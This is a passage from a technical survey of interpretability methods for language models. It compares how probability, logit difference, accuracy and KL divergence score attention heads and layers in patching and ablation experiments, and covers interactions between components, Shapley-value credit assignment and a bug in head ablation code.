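Probability failed more clearly on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. When Zhang and Nanda repeated their head-by-head search with each measure, logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, but probability missed 11.10.

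In the corrupted run, with "Mary" in place of the second "John", the average probability of the original correct name was only 0.03. Restoring a head can't reduce that probability below zero, so the lowest possible score was −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so the detection threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. To reach it, a head had to remove at least nine-tenths of the remaining probability. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was not detected even though it removed nearly three-quarters of the probability.

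The problem got worse with stronger corruption. When the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both negative heads. Logit difference could still detect them.

Switching measures wasn't always enough, since probability and logit difference each found only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every combination of method and measure found all three. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in earlier work on this task, different combinations detected different parts of the circuit and none recovered all of it.

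**Patching several layers at once.** Zhang and Nanda also scored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in two ways. They restored all the layers together, or restored each one separately and added up the effects. For GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the peak from restoring layers together was 1.40 times as high as the peak from adding up separate effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring a single layer gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

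Measuring effects in probability can by itself create a gap like this. If two layers each add 2 to the logit of a token at 0.1%, each raises its probability by 0.6 points alone, but together they raise it by 5.1 points. This can't fully explain the gap, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across the measures and corruption methods tested. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring several layers also stops corrupted information from passing between them, or that the layers together perform a step none can perform alone. They advise trying single layers first and treating a window's score as a joint effect.

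Their experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched only clean activations into corrupted runs.

### When accuracy and logit difference disagree

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) directly compares a rank-based measure with logit difference in three models that each use about one billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but sends each token through only 8 of its 64 specialised subnetworks, called experts.

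Xu tested each model on four tasks: the indirect-object task, completing a date range with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two cities a named person lives in. For each task, Xu chose small groups of heads by their attention patterns, replaced the heads' outputs with averages, and measured the change in top-1 accuracy and logit difference. As a control, Xu removed the same number of heads from the same layers, using ten random selections.

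The two measures already disagreed about the intact models on the indirect-object task:

| Measure | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name ranked first | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Right name above the subject | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Logit difference | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.95 |

OLMoE chose between the two names as reliably as the others did. Its accuracy was lower because function words or punctuation outranked both names on about 41% of prompts.

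Removing five S-inhibition heads from OLMoE changed its accuracy by 0.6 points but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Removing five name movers lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 points for random heads. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the S-inhibition heads did nothing.

Xu's explanation is that the name movers determine which token wins and the S-inhibition heads determine its margin. The results would also make sense if the two groups of heads affected different competing tokens. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 12, "the" 11.5 and "John" 8. If removing the S-inhibition heads raises "John" to 11, the logit difference falls from 4 to 1, but "Mary" still ranks first. If removing the name movers lowers "Mary" to 11, the logit difference falls only to 3, but "the" now ranks first. Accuracy depends on the highest-scoring competitor,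 which in OLMoE is often neither name.

OLMo showed a similar gap between logit difference and accuracy on the date task, probably for a different reason. Removing the five heads that attended most to the starting year reduced the logit difference by 1.98 from about 5.0, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points from 99.6%. The original margins were apparently large enough that nearly all answers stayed correct.

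In Pythia, removing the name movers alone raised accuracy on the indirect-object task by 7 points, and removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, to 37.6%, and changed the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model now slightly preferred the subject on average. Accuracy shows that the model got worse, but only the logit difference shows this reversal. Adding the separate effects of the two groups would also have underestimated the combined loss in accuracy by about half.

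Across all 12 combinations of task and model, no two had the same main group of heads with a similar effect. The table gives the change in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, for the main group of heads that Xu tested in each case:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Later year | Starting-year heads, −69 | Starting-year heads, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
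| Next in sequence | Successor heads, −38 | Successor heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Person's city | City-attending heads, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Xu selected successor heads for attending to the latest item in the sequence, although the strongest one in Pythia mostly attended to the token before that item.

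Removing Pythia's starting-year heads caused a 69-point loss, while removing random heads from the same layers caused no loss. OLMo's successor heads were all in the first layer, where removing five random heads caused an average loss of 57.5 points. Most of the 81-point loss from removing the successor heads may therefore reflect damage to the model's basic processing of its input.

The +37 in the last row is an improvement from 49.0% to 86.4%. Xu found that each of the five heads interfered with the task, and that four attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. A head can therefore attend to the right place and still make the answer worse.

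Xu's findings warrant caution because GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' experiments on very similar sentences. The set-ups must differ in some detail, and if that difference also made words other than names more likely, it could explain part of OLMoE's low accuracy. Xu also tested only one trained copy of each model.

Xu recommends reporting both measures. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy, the correct token's logit and the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token). In one of its ablations on Pythia 1B, the loss changed by 1.95 standard deviations while the correct token's logit changed by 52.5. The paper treats the logit as the more sensitive measure and attributes the gap to how the loss is aggregated. But an ablation that lowered every logit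 by a similar amount would produce the same pattern, because a shift shared by all tokens doesn't change the loss. Checking the logits of a few wrong answers would distinguish the two explanations.

### Choosing the wrong answer

OLMoE also shows the main weakness of logit difference, which is that the result depends on what wrong answer the researcher chooses. The model looks nearly perfect when measured against "John", but it would often fail against the most likely function word.

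One remedy is to compare the correct or original answer with several alternatives. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies a model that states its confidence using ten categories, and subtracts the average logit of the other nine categories from the logit of the model's original choice. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) study how an assigned identity, such as "good student", affects answers to multiple-choice questions. They measure the change in the correct option's logit minus the average change over all four options. Because that average includes the correct option, a component that adds 1 to the correct option's logit and leaves the others unchanged scores 0.75.

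Averaging over the wrong answers makes the result depend less on the choice of any one of them, but it can hide a change in the one that matters most. If a component adds 3 to the score of one of nine wrong answers, the average rises by only 1/3, even though that answer may now rank first. Poonia and Jain also checked whether patching made the correct option the highest of the four, which would catch such a case.

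Some tasks have many right answers. For the date task, researchers can add up probabilities on each side of the starting year:

probability difference = Σ p(later years) − Σ p(the starting year and earlier ones)

*Beyond Patching* (2026) uses this form and also reports probability differences for tasks with a single answer, because they are easier to compare across prompts that leave very different amounts of probability for the candidate answers. A probability difference always lies between −1 and 1, so it saturates, and a component's score again depends on what other components have already contributed.

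### Damage that looks like recovery

A corrupted prompt usually makes the model confident in the wrong answer, so the logit difference starts well below zero. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. If the damage makes all tokens about equally likely, the logit difference moves towards zero. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a patch that removes the model's preference entirely gets a normalised score of 0.5, as if it had restored half of the behaviour.

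In the fruit experiment on Qwen, zeroing layer 12's attention output moved the corrupted prompt's logit difference from −10.72 to 0.08. Under the normalised formula, this would be 54% recovery, although a vector of zeros contains no information about which fruit is missing.

Normalisation causes other problems too. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and that the formula is undefined when the clean and corrupted runs have the same logit difference. The formula can also give a high score to a patch that makes the model more wrong. Suppose the model gets a prompt wrong, with a logit difference of −2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. A patch that lowers it to −3 scores (−3 + 1) / (−2 + 1) = 2. The paper divides by the absolute value of the denominator instead, which changes this score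 to −2.

Scores above 1 can have a real cause. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) attributes them to ablations that remove pathways supporting the wrong answer. On its grammatical-agreement task, the circuit alone was 77.7% accurate, compared with 76.4% for the original model. A circuit that is more accurate than the model is still an incomplete account of it, because it leaves out whatever lowered the model's accuracy.

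The simplest check is to look at each answer's logit separately. Suppose that in the corrupted run the correct answer, "Mary", has a logit of 8 and "John" has a logit of 12. One patch raises "Mary" to 12 and another lowers "John" to 8. Both bring the logit difference to zero, but only the first adds support for "Mary". The second might be damaging the model, or it might be restoring a mechanism that suppresses the wrong name. Damage is more likely if the patch also flattens the logits of unrelated tokens. The log-probability of the correct answer also helps, since damage would rarely make that answer more probable.

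### KL divergence in circuit discovery

KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, but it penalises any departure from the original output, including an improvement. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) made it the main criterion in ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output, testing one connection between components at a time. It replaces the signal along that connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt and measures the divergence from the intact model's output. If the divergence grows by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

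On the date task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. That run used probability difference. To compare measures more systematically, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and calculated how well it separated the connections in a known circuit from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about chance:

| Task | KL divergence | The task's usual measure |
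|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 (logit difference) |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 (probability difference) |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 (logit difference) |

One problem with logit difference was that the search could make it too large. Some of the small circuits the search found for the indirect-object task had logit differences above 15, several times the intact model's.

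Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed measure they tried, but its advantage depended on the algorithm. A method that scores components by the measure's slope recovered the indirect-object circuit better with logit difference (0.836) than with KL divergence (0.789). The known circuits may also contain mistakes, because researchers assembled them by hand.

KL divergence should be good at finding negative components. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so keeping the head doesn't help a search that favors a high logit difference. ACDC never found the negative name movers with logit difference. It found them with KL divergence, but only at a threshold so low that it kept 443 connections, including some to heads outside the known circuit.

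Those extra heads may appear because of KL divergence's main drawback: it also responds to changes the researcher doesn't care about. A head that affects whether "the" or "a" is more likely can get a high score on a task about names. KL divergence is useful for checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's whole output, but less useful for finding what makes the model predict "Mary" rather than "John".

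Rounding errors can also make small KL divergences wrong. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that standard code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, loses accuracy when two distributions are close. The true divergence is then tiny, but the code calculates it by adding and subtracting much larger numbers, whose rounding errors can exceed the divergence itself. The result is sometimes negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. These errors affected between 19% and 59% of the connection scores in the researchers' GPT-2 circuit experiments.

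Their repair calculates the divergence directly from the logits, using only terms that can't be negative, and it eliminated almost all the errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding becomes a problem when the divergence approaches about 0.00000006, far below the thresholds of 0.004 and above that Conmy and colleagues report for GPT-2 small. Rounding is therefore more likely to misrank connections that hardly matter than to hide an important one.

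A circuit can have a lower KL divergence than another and still match fewer of the model's answers. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four search methods, including ACDC. On four language-model tasks, the circuit with the lower KL divergence matched fewer of the model's answers on held-out prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Logit difference and probability difference also sometimes gave the better score to the circuit that matched fewer answers.

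For three of the four tasks, Geng and colleagues judged the circuits by whether they gave the same answers as the model, a yes-or-no measure. They acknowledge that such a measure may rank circuits differently from KL divergence, so some disagreement is expected. But in a separate test that replaced signals with zeros, the circuits that KL divergence wrongly favoured on the date task were 25.5 percentage points worse on average, a gap that a few close calls are unlikely to explain.

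### Counting only credible changes of answer

Another way to guard against damage is to count a change of answer only if the allowed answers still have enough probability. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a different prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded when the answer flipped. They counted a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together still had a probability of at least 0.30.

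Without this requirement, a patch that destroyed the prediction could still count as a flip if it left both words with almost no probability but "cat" slightly ahead. When the researchers inserted a random vector of matching size, only about 2% of cases counted as flips under the rule, but changing whether the number met the condition flipped the answer in nearly every case at the layers that carried this information.

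The requirement filters out destructive patches, but counting flips still ignores shifts too small to cause one. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore also calculated how far each patch moved the logit difference towards its value in the other prompt. Replacing only the part of the state along a direction that tracked whether the condition was true moved the logit difference 67% of the way, compared with 3% for a random direction.

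The cut-off of 0.30 suits a task where the prompt calls for one of two words and the model nearly always predicts one of them. On the indirect-object task, OLMoE often ranks another word above both names even without patching, so the same cut-off could reject results from a model that is working normally.

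## Dividing credit among components that act together

Most of the scores described so far come from changing one component at a time. In the four-head example, with the competitors' logits between 4.1 and 4.9, removing either B or C alone leaves the correct token at rank 0. Removing both lowers the token's logit from 6 to 4 and puts it at rank 50. Adding the two separate scores would have predicted no change in rank.

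### Joint effects and interactions

Researchers call the gap between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects an interaction:

interaction(B, C) = effect of removing both − effect of removing B − effect of removing C

The interaction is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 places when measured by rank, but 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 when measured by the correct token's logit. The heads in this example don't affect one another, so the interaction comes entirely from the step in the rank metric. In a real model, an interaction can also arise because one component reads another's output or compensates for its loss. Rank alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

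Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the joint effect of a set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. Four heads have 11 such terms, and the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million.

To see how much these terms matter in GPT-2 small, they replaced the outputs of groups of heads with outputs from prompts that name three unrelated people, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

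| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing every head did less damage than replacing the circuit alone. The effects of replacing the circuit and the other 118 heads separately add up to 6.19, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. The other heads support the correct name when the circuit is intact. After the circuit has been replaced, replacing them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1, so they must have been favouring the wrong name, and no single score could describe their effect in both situations.

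The sign of an interaction can also indicate whether two components depend on each other or can substitute for each other. The interaction is negative when both components have to work, as in an AND structure, because removing one leaves less for the other's removal to break. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that helps detect the repeated name had a negative interaction. The interaction is positive when two components can substitute for each other. For example, the effect of backup head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were removed.

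But the effects of backup heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 hardly changed, even though these are among the four backups that most resemble name movers. They seem to function in much the same way whether or not the name movers are present. The compensation that Gong and colleagues measured across all eight backups may therefore be spread unevenly among them, although they measured direct contributions and this experiment measured total effects.

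A single head also interacts with the rest of the model, so the two directions of activation patching can disagree. Corrupting name mover 9.9 in a clean run lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while restoring it in a corrupted run raised the difference by 2.58. The head ranks twelfth of 144 by the effect of corrupting it and first by the effect of restoring it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that this kind of interaction tends to shrink as the clean and corrupted activations get closer together, and disappears if everything downstream is linear. On a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, heads ranked almost identically in the two directions, with a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

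Choosing very similar prompts makes single-head scores more consistent, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, it still contained a repeated name, so the corruption had little effect on heads that detect repetition. All four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect repetition, dropped out of the top 26.

### Following one connection at a time

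Joint ablation can show that a set of components matters, but not how its members are connected. Path patching tests a connection by changing only what A sends to B:

new input to B = old input − A's original output + A's output on the other prompt

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines direct and total effects in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using multiple-choice questions with options A to D. Head 18 in layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect. It moves information about the correct option to the end of the prompt, where later heads use it to find the matching letter, so most of its credit belongs to its connection with those heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers couldn't fully explain.

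Testing every route is impractical even in a small model. A signal from a head in GPT-2 small's first layer can pass through any of the 12 heads in the next layer or skip that layer, and the same is true at each of the 11 later layers. That gives 13¹¹, or about 1.8 trillion routes, before counting the MLP layers. Researchers usually work backwards from the output and keep the connections that matter when tested alone. This makes the search manageable, but it can miss two routes if each can compensate for the loss of the other.

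Another approach is to remove some components while holding certain later ones at their original outputs, so the later ones can't compensate. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) averages over many choices of which components to remove and which to hold, because researchers rarely know in advance which components are backups. On the indirect-object task, ordinary patching gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and the backup name movers 0.74. With the averaging, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

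Holding later heads fixed also blocks the legitimate indirect effects that pass through them. That may be why the circuits found for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B got worse when the researchers held every eligible later head fixed.

### The Shapley value

None of these experiments divides a joint effect among the components that produced it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games played by groups, does. It adds the components one at a time, records how much each one improves the result, and averages over every possible order:

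Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [ v(components before i, plus i) − v(components before i) ]

v is the result a set of components produces together. The shares always add up to the joint effect, and two components that change v by the same amount when added to any set get equal shares.

For the four heads, let v be the number of rank places gained, starting from rank 50 with no heads present. The competitors' logits lie between 4.1 and 4.9, so the correct token reaches rank 0 once its logit is 5 or more. The heads can be added in 24 orders. If A is added first or second, the third head added raises the logit to at least 5. If A is added third or fourth, A itself does this. A therefore gets all 50 places in 12 orders, and B, C and D each get them in four. That gives A a Shapley value of 25 and each of the others 8.33.

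This is exactly the 3:1 ratio of their logit contributions, which looks like a complete solution. But the match is a coincidence, as moving the competitors shows:

| Logits of the 50 competitors | Share of A | Share of each of B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 2.9 | 37.5 | 4.17 |
| 3.1 to 3.9 | 37.5 | 4.17 |
| 4.1 to 4.9 | 25 | 8.33 |
| 5.1 to 5.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 6.1 to 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

Even when credit is averaged over all the orders in which the heads can be added, it depends on the threshold the token must pass. When the competitors score between 5.1 and 5.9, the token needs all four heads to outrank them, so the head added last gets all the credit. Each head is last equally often, so the four receive equal shares. When the competitors score between 2.1 and 3.9, A gets nine times as much credit as B.

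If v is the correct token's logit instead, A gets 3 and the others get 1 each in every row. Each head adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the heads are added, so its average contribution equals its direct logit attribution. Changing the metric from rank to logit therefore fixes the problem when components don't interact, and the Shapley calculation is useful only when they do.

A Shapley value doesn't identify the kind of interaction that produced it. Suppose two components produce a result worth 1. If both are needed, the one added last gets the credit, and if either is enough, the one added first gets it. Averaged over the two orders, each component gets one half in both cases. Removing one component at a time would score each of them 1 if both are needed and 0 if either is enough, so the single removals and the interaction contain information that the Shapley value averages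 away.

### The cost of exact calculation

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the result for every possible set of components. Four heads form 16 sets, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can estimate the value by averaging over random orders of the heads, but each order takes about 144 runs of the model per prompt.

The estimates can be noisy when the metric moves in large steps. In the four-head example, an estimate from 100 random orders would typically miss B's true value of 8.33 by about 1.9 places, because each order credits B with either 50 places or none. *Mechanist* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, discusses Shapley estimates for a model's inputs and advises researchers to report both the amount of computation and the approximation error. The same advice makes sense for estimates of the importance of heads.

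Dividing credit among very few parts keeps the calculation exact. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) does this within a single attention head, which has three inputs. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Each input can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, so only eight combinations need testing. The three inputs' shares of credit add up to the head's total importance.

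Other studies use SHAP, a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) used average SHAP values to choose which heads to zero on code-completion tasks such as closing brackets. Few heads had sizeable values, so the researchers often zeroed fewer heads than their limit allowed.

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses measurements of attention heads as inputs to a separate classifier and calculates a SHAP value for each head. A high value means the head's measurements help the classifier make its prediction. The language model might give the same answer without that head.

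Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use a method that resembles a Shapley calculation. They remove random sets of heads and compare the average effect of sets that contain a given head with that of equally large sets that don't. This ranks the heads rather than dividing credit among them. In the four-head example, with effects measured by rank, A would score about 17 and the others about −6 each, although every head contributes.

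JuntaLearner is a faster alternative to sampling, which is too slow for large models. It is trained to find sets of heads whose joint removal greatly changes the logit difference, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. On Llama-3.1-8B, this took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately.

JuntaLearner's circuits were only slightly better than those found by single-head patching. The researchers scored each method by how much damage removing its top-ranked heads did, with 1 meaning as much damage as replacing every head. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with one configuration per model, and single-head patching scored 0.64. Considering sets of heads clearly matters for the name movers and their backups, but this result suggests that single-head scores are often good enough to find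 an effective circuit.

### How widely models share the work

How often credit needs dividing depends on how many components contribute to a typical prediction. *Summing Up the Facts* studied this for factual recall, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The paper identified four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", whatever the question |
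| Relation heads | Many countries, whatever the subject |
| Mixed heads | Both kinds of token, with an extra push for the right answer |
| MLP layers | Many countries, without favouring the right one |

"Italy" ranks first because subject heads and relation heads both promote it. A subject head alone might promote "Rome" just as strongly, and a relation head alone might promote "Spain" more strongly.

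Standard tests can easily miss part of what relation heads contribute. When the researchers patched the strongest relation heads with their output from another prompt, performance did not fall on average, because these heads promote much the same countries for any subject. The logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" would also miss a head that raises both equally, even though such a head can move "Italy" above all the words that aren't countries.

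Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the average of all four answer letters. Over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers made up 80% of all the positive contributions, and a long tail of small contributions made up the rest. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance, so the group was close to sufficient, although no single component in it was.

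That 80% leaves out components that lower the correct letter's logit. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows how much such a choice can matter. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and divided it into 46,080 components, counting each MLP neuron and each dimension of an attention head's output separately. Oskin then counted how many components it takes to reach 90% of their total contribution to the predicted token's logit, a number that depends on how the total is defined.

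Suppose two components add 6 and 4 to a logit, a thousand others add 0.1 each, and another thousand subtract 0.1 each. The table compares this invented case with the median over 115 predictions in Oskin's model:

| How contributions are totalled | Total in the invented case | Needed for 90% in the invented case | Needed for 90% in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net, with negatives subtracted | 10 | 2 | 53 |
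| Positives only | 110 | 892 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values, ignoring signs | 210 | 1,792 | 23,971 |

Oskin argues for using the net total, reasoning that most of the opposing contributions come from the model maintaining its internal state rather than from evidence against the predicted token. Ablation gives this some support. Removing the 13 components with the largest contributions typically changed the prediction, while removing 13 random ones rarely did.

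The small contributions still affect the logit. In the invented case, removing only the thousand negative components would raise it by 100. The net count is best for finding a few components that nearly account for the final logit, while the absolute count shows how many components push it in either direction. A claim that a prediction depends on 53 components, or on 24,000, means little without the method used to total their contributions.

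The size of the units also affects how concentrated a result looks. Chinchilla's count of 45 components is far smaller than the count of 11,974, and both include only positive contributions. But an MLP layer's score is already a net total, in which opposing contributions from thousands of its neurons have cancelled. Comparing each letter with the average of the four also removes any effect they all share.

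Oskin also found that eight components were typically enough to produce the predicted token when every other component at that position was zeroed. Eight components chosen at random were never enough. But searches from a random starting point usually found a different set, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no components in common. A sufficient set therefore isn't necessarily the only one, and components outside it may deserve as much credit as those inside.

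The contributions of components in the intact model don't add up to the effect of removing them together. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors at once, the token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their summed contributions, because the remaining components compensated.

### Sign errors in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, November 2026) shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility for even a single wrong token. The researchers tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on matrix determinants and integration by parts. They collected solutions in which a model's only arithmetic mistake was writing a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. For each error, they replayed the solution up to the wrong sign and measured how far that sign's logit exceeded the correct sign's.

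Zeroing candidate attention heads one at a time reduced the lead by at most 0.46 logits, so none of them alone accounted for the error. Direct logit attribution gave most of the credit to a few late MLP layers, so the small effect of each head is not evidence that many heads jointly produced the error.

The sign signal did seem to be spread across those layers. Removing it from one layer had almost no effect, except at the last layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Removing it from five layers together reduced the wrong sign's lead in that model by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that several layers write the same sign, so the others can compensate when it is removed from one.

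The same test had almost no effect in Mistral-Small and Phi-4. In Phi-4, replacing the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with their averages (mean ablation) reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a typical lead of 17.8 on determinants. Compensation might explain this. Another possible explanation is that mean ablation preserves any push towards a minus sign that a layer gives on every prompt, and at least one of Phi-4's layers seemed to give such a push. A small effect from ablating components together is therefore weak evidence that those components contributed little.

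### Whether a head is the right unit

All these calculations take the list of components as given, but when the metric is rank, even the Shapley value depends on that list. Suppose the competitors' logits are between 5.1 and 5.9, and three heads that add 1 each take the place of A. The model now has six equal heads, which get 8.33 places each, so the three that replaced A get 25 in total. As a single head, A got 12.5, although it added the same amount to the logit. With the logit as the metric, A and the three heads that replaced it would both get a total of 3.

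A model may not use its attention heads as separate units. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention features, or recognisable kinds of information that attention moves between tokens. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, using 100,000 features that could each use any weighted combination of the layer's heads. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret.

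Features also seemed to spread across layers. A tool trained on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two tools trained on one layer each. If several heads represent a feature only in combination, dividing its credit among them may not be meaningful.

Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and the evidence is indirect because a restricted replacement can perform worse if it is harder to train, even when the original model keeps its features in separate heads. In *HeadVis*, a later Anthropic paper, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still suspect that some features are spread over several heads, but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

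Researchers have found the reverse problem, a single head with several jobs. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from the second part of a year to the first, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to an earlier one. An average importance score for this head over mixed text would combine these three unrelated jobs, so it would depend largely on how many years, long words and line breaks the test set contained.

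Researchers can sometimes score parts of a component instead of the whole. An attention head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so *Summing Up the Facts* could split each mixed head's contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the rest of the question.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) calculate how much of the connection between two features passes through each head. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about "Aunt Sally" and had to complete a later "Aunt" with "Sally". When the researchers weakened the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name in the heads that carried most of the connection, the model began to predict generic aunt names. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to produce this effect.

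But when they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. Much of the apparent spread therefore came from heads whose attention patterns shifted after the intervention. The number of heads a researcher must disable can overstate how many contributed in the original run.

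## Controls that separate a key component from an artefact

Every ablation score depends on the code removing the right thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, an audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small, Juli Huang explains how one program failed to do this, then tests how well a correctly measured score supports causal claims.

### Zeroing a mixture of heads

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer first produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. The result is another 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Number i of that result is a sum over all the heads:

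output(i) = w(i,1)·h₁ + w(i,2)·h₂ + … + w(i,12)·h₁₂

Here h₁ to h₁₂ are the 64-number outputs of the heads, and the w's are the matching parts of row i of the projection. To remove the third head, a researcher sets h₃ to zero before the projection. The program Huang audited instead set 64 of the final 768 numbers to zero. That deletes part of every head's contribution but leaves most of the third head's in place. Because the list has 768 entries both before and after the projection, the code runs without an error.

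Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. Each prompt gives four common words and then repeats the first three, as in "river table cloud seven. river table cloud", and the correct next word is the fourth. Huang scored each of the 144 heads by how much ablating it lowered the correct word's log-probability. The scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five highest-scoring heads did not overlap.

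The correlation is the stronger evidence, since two lists of five heads drawn at random from 144 would also share no heads about 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

A researcher can catch the mistake by ablating one head and comparing the output projection's input before and after. Only that head's 64 numbers should change.

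### When accuracy has no room to move

Huang measured log-probability in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A fall of 1 nat divides the probability by e, or about 2.72.

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of a set of simple sums. Accuracy on the sums can't fall further, so no head can look important for arithmetic by that measure. Accuracy on the copying task can fall, but only if removing a head changes the model's top prediction. The average log-probability of the correct answer was −7.44 nats on the sums and −0.83 nats on copying, so it can still fall on both tasks.

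A log-probability of −0.83 nats corresponds to a probability of about 44%. If removing a head lowered this to 29%, the correct word could easily still come first, in which case neither accuracy nor rank would change. Rank does better than accuracy on the sums, because the correct answer can still drop from, say, rank 300 to rank 500, where accuracy would stay at zero.

### Held-out data and matched heads

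The highest of 144 scores is probably high partly by luck. Huang therefore chose the top five heads using half of the 200 copying prompts and measured their effect on the other half (the held-out data).

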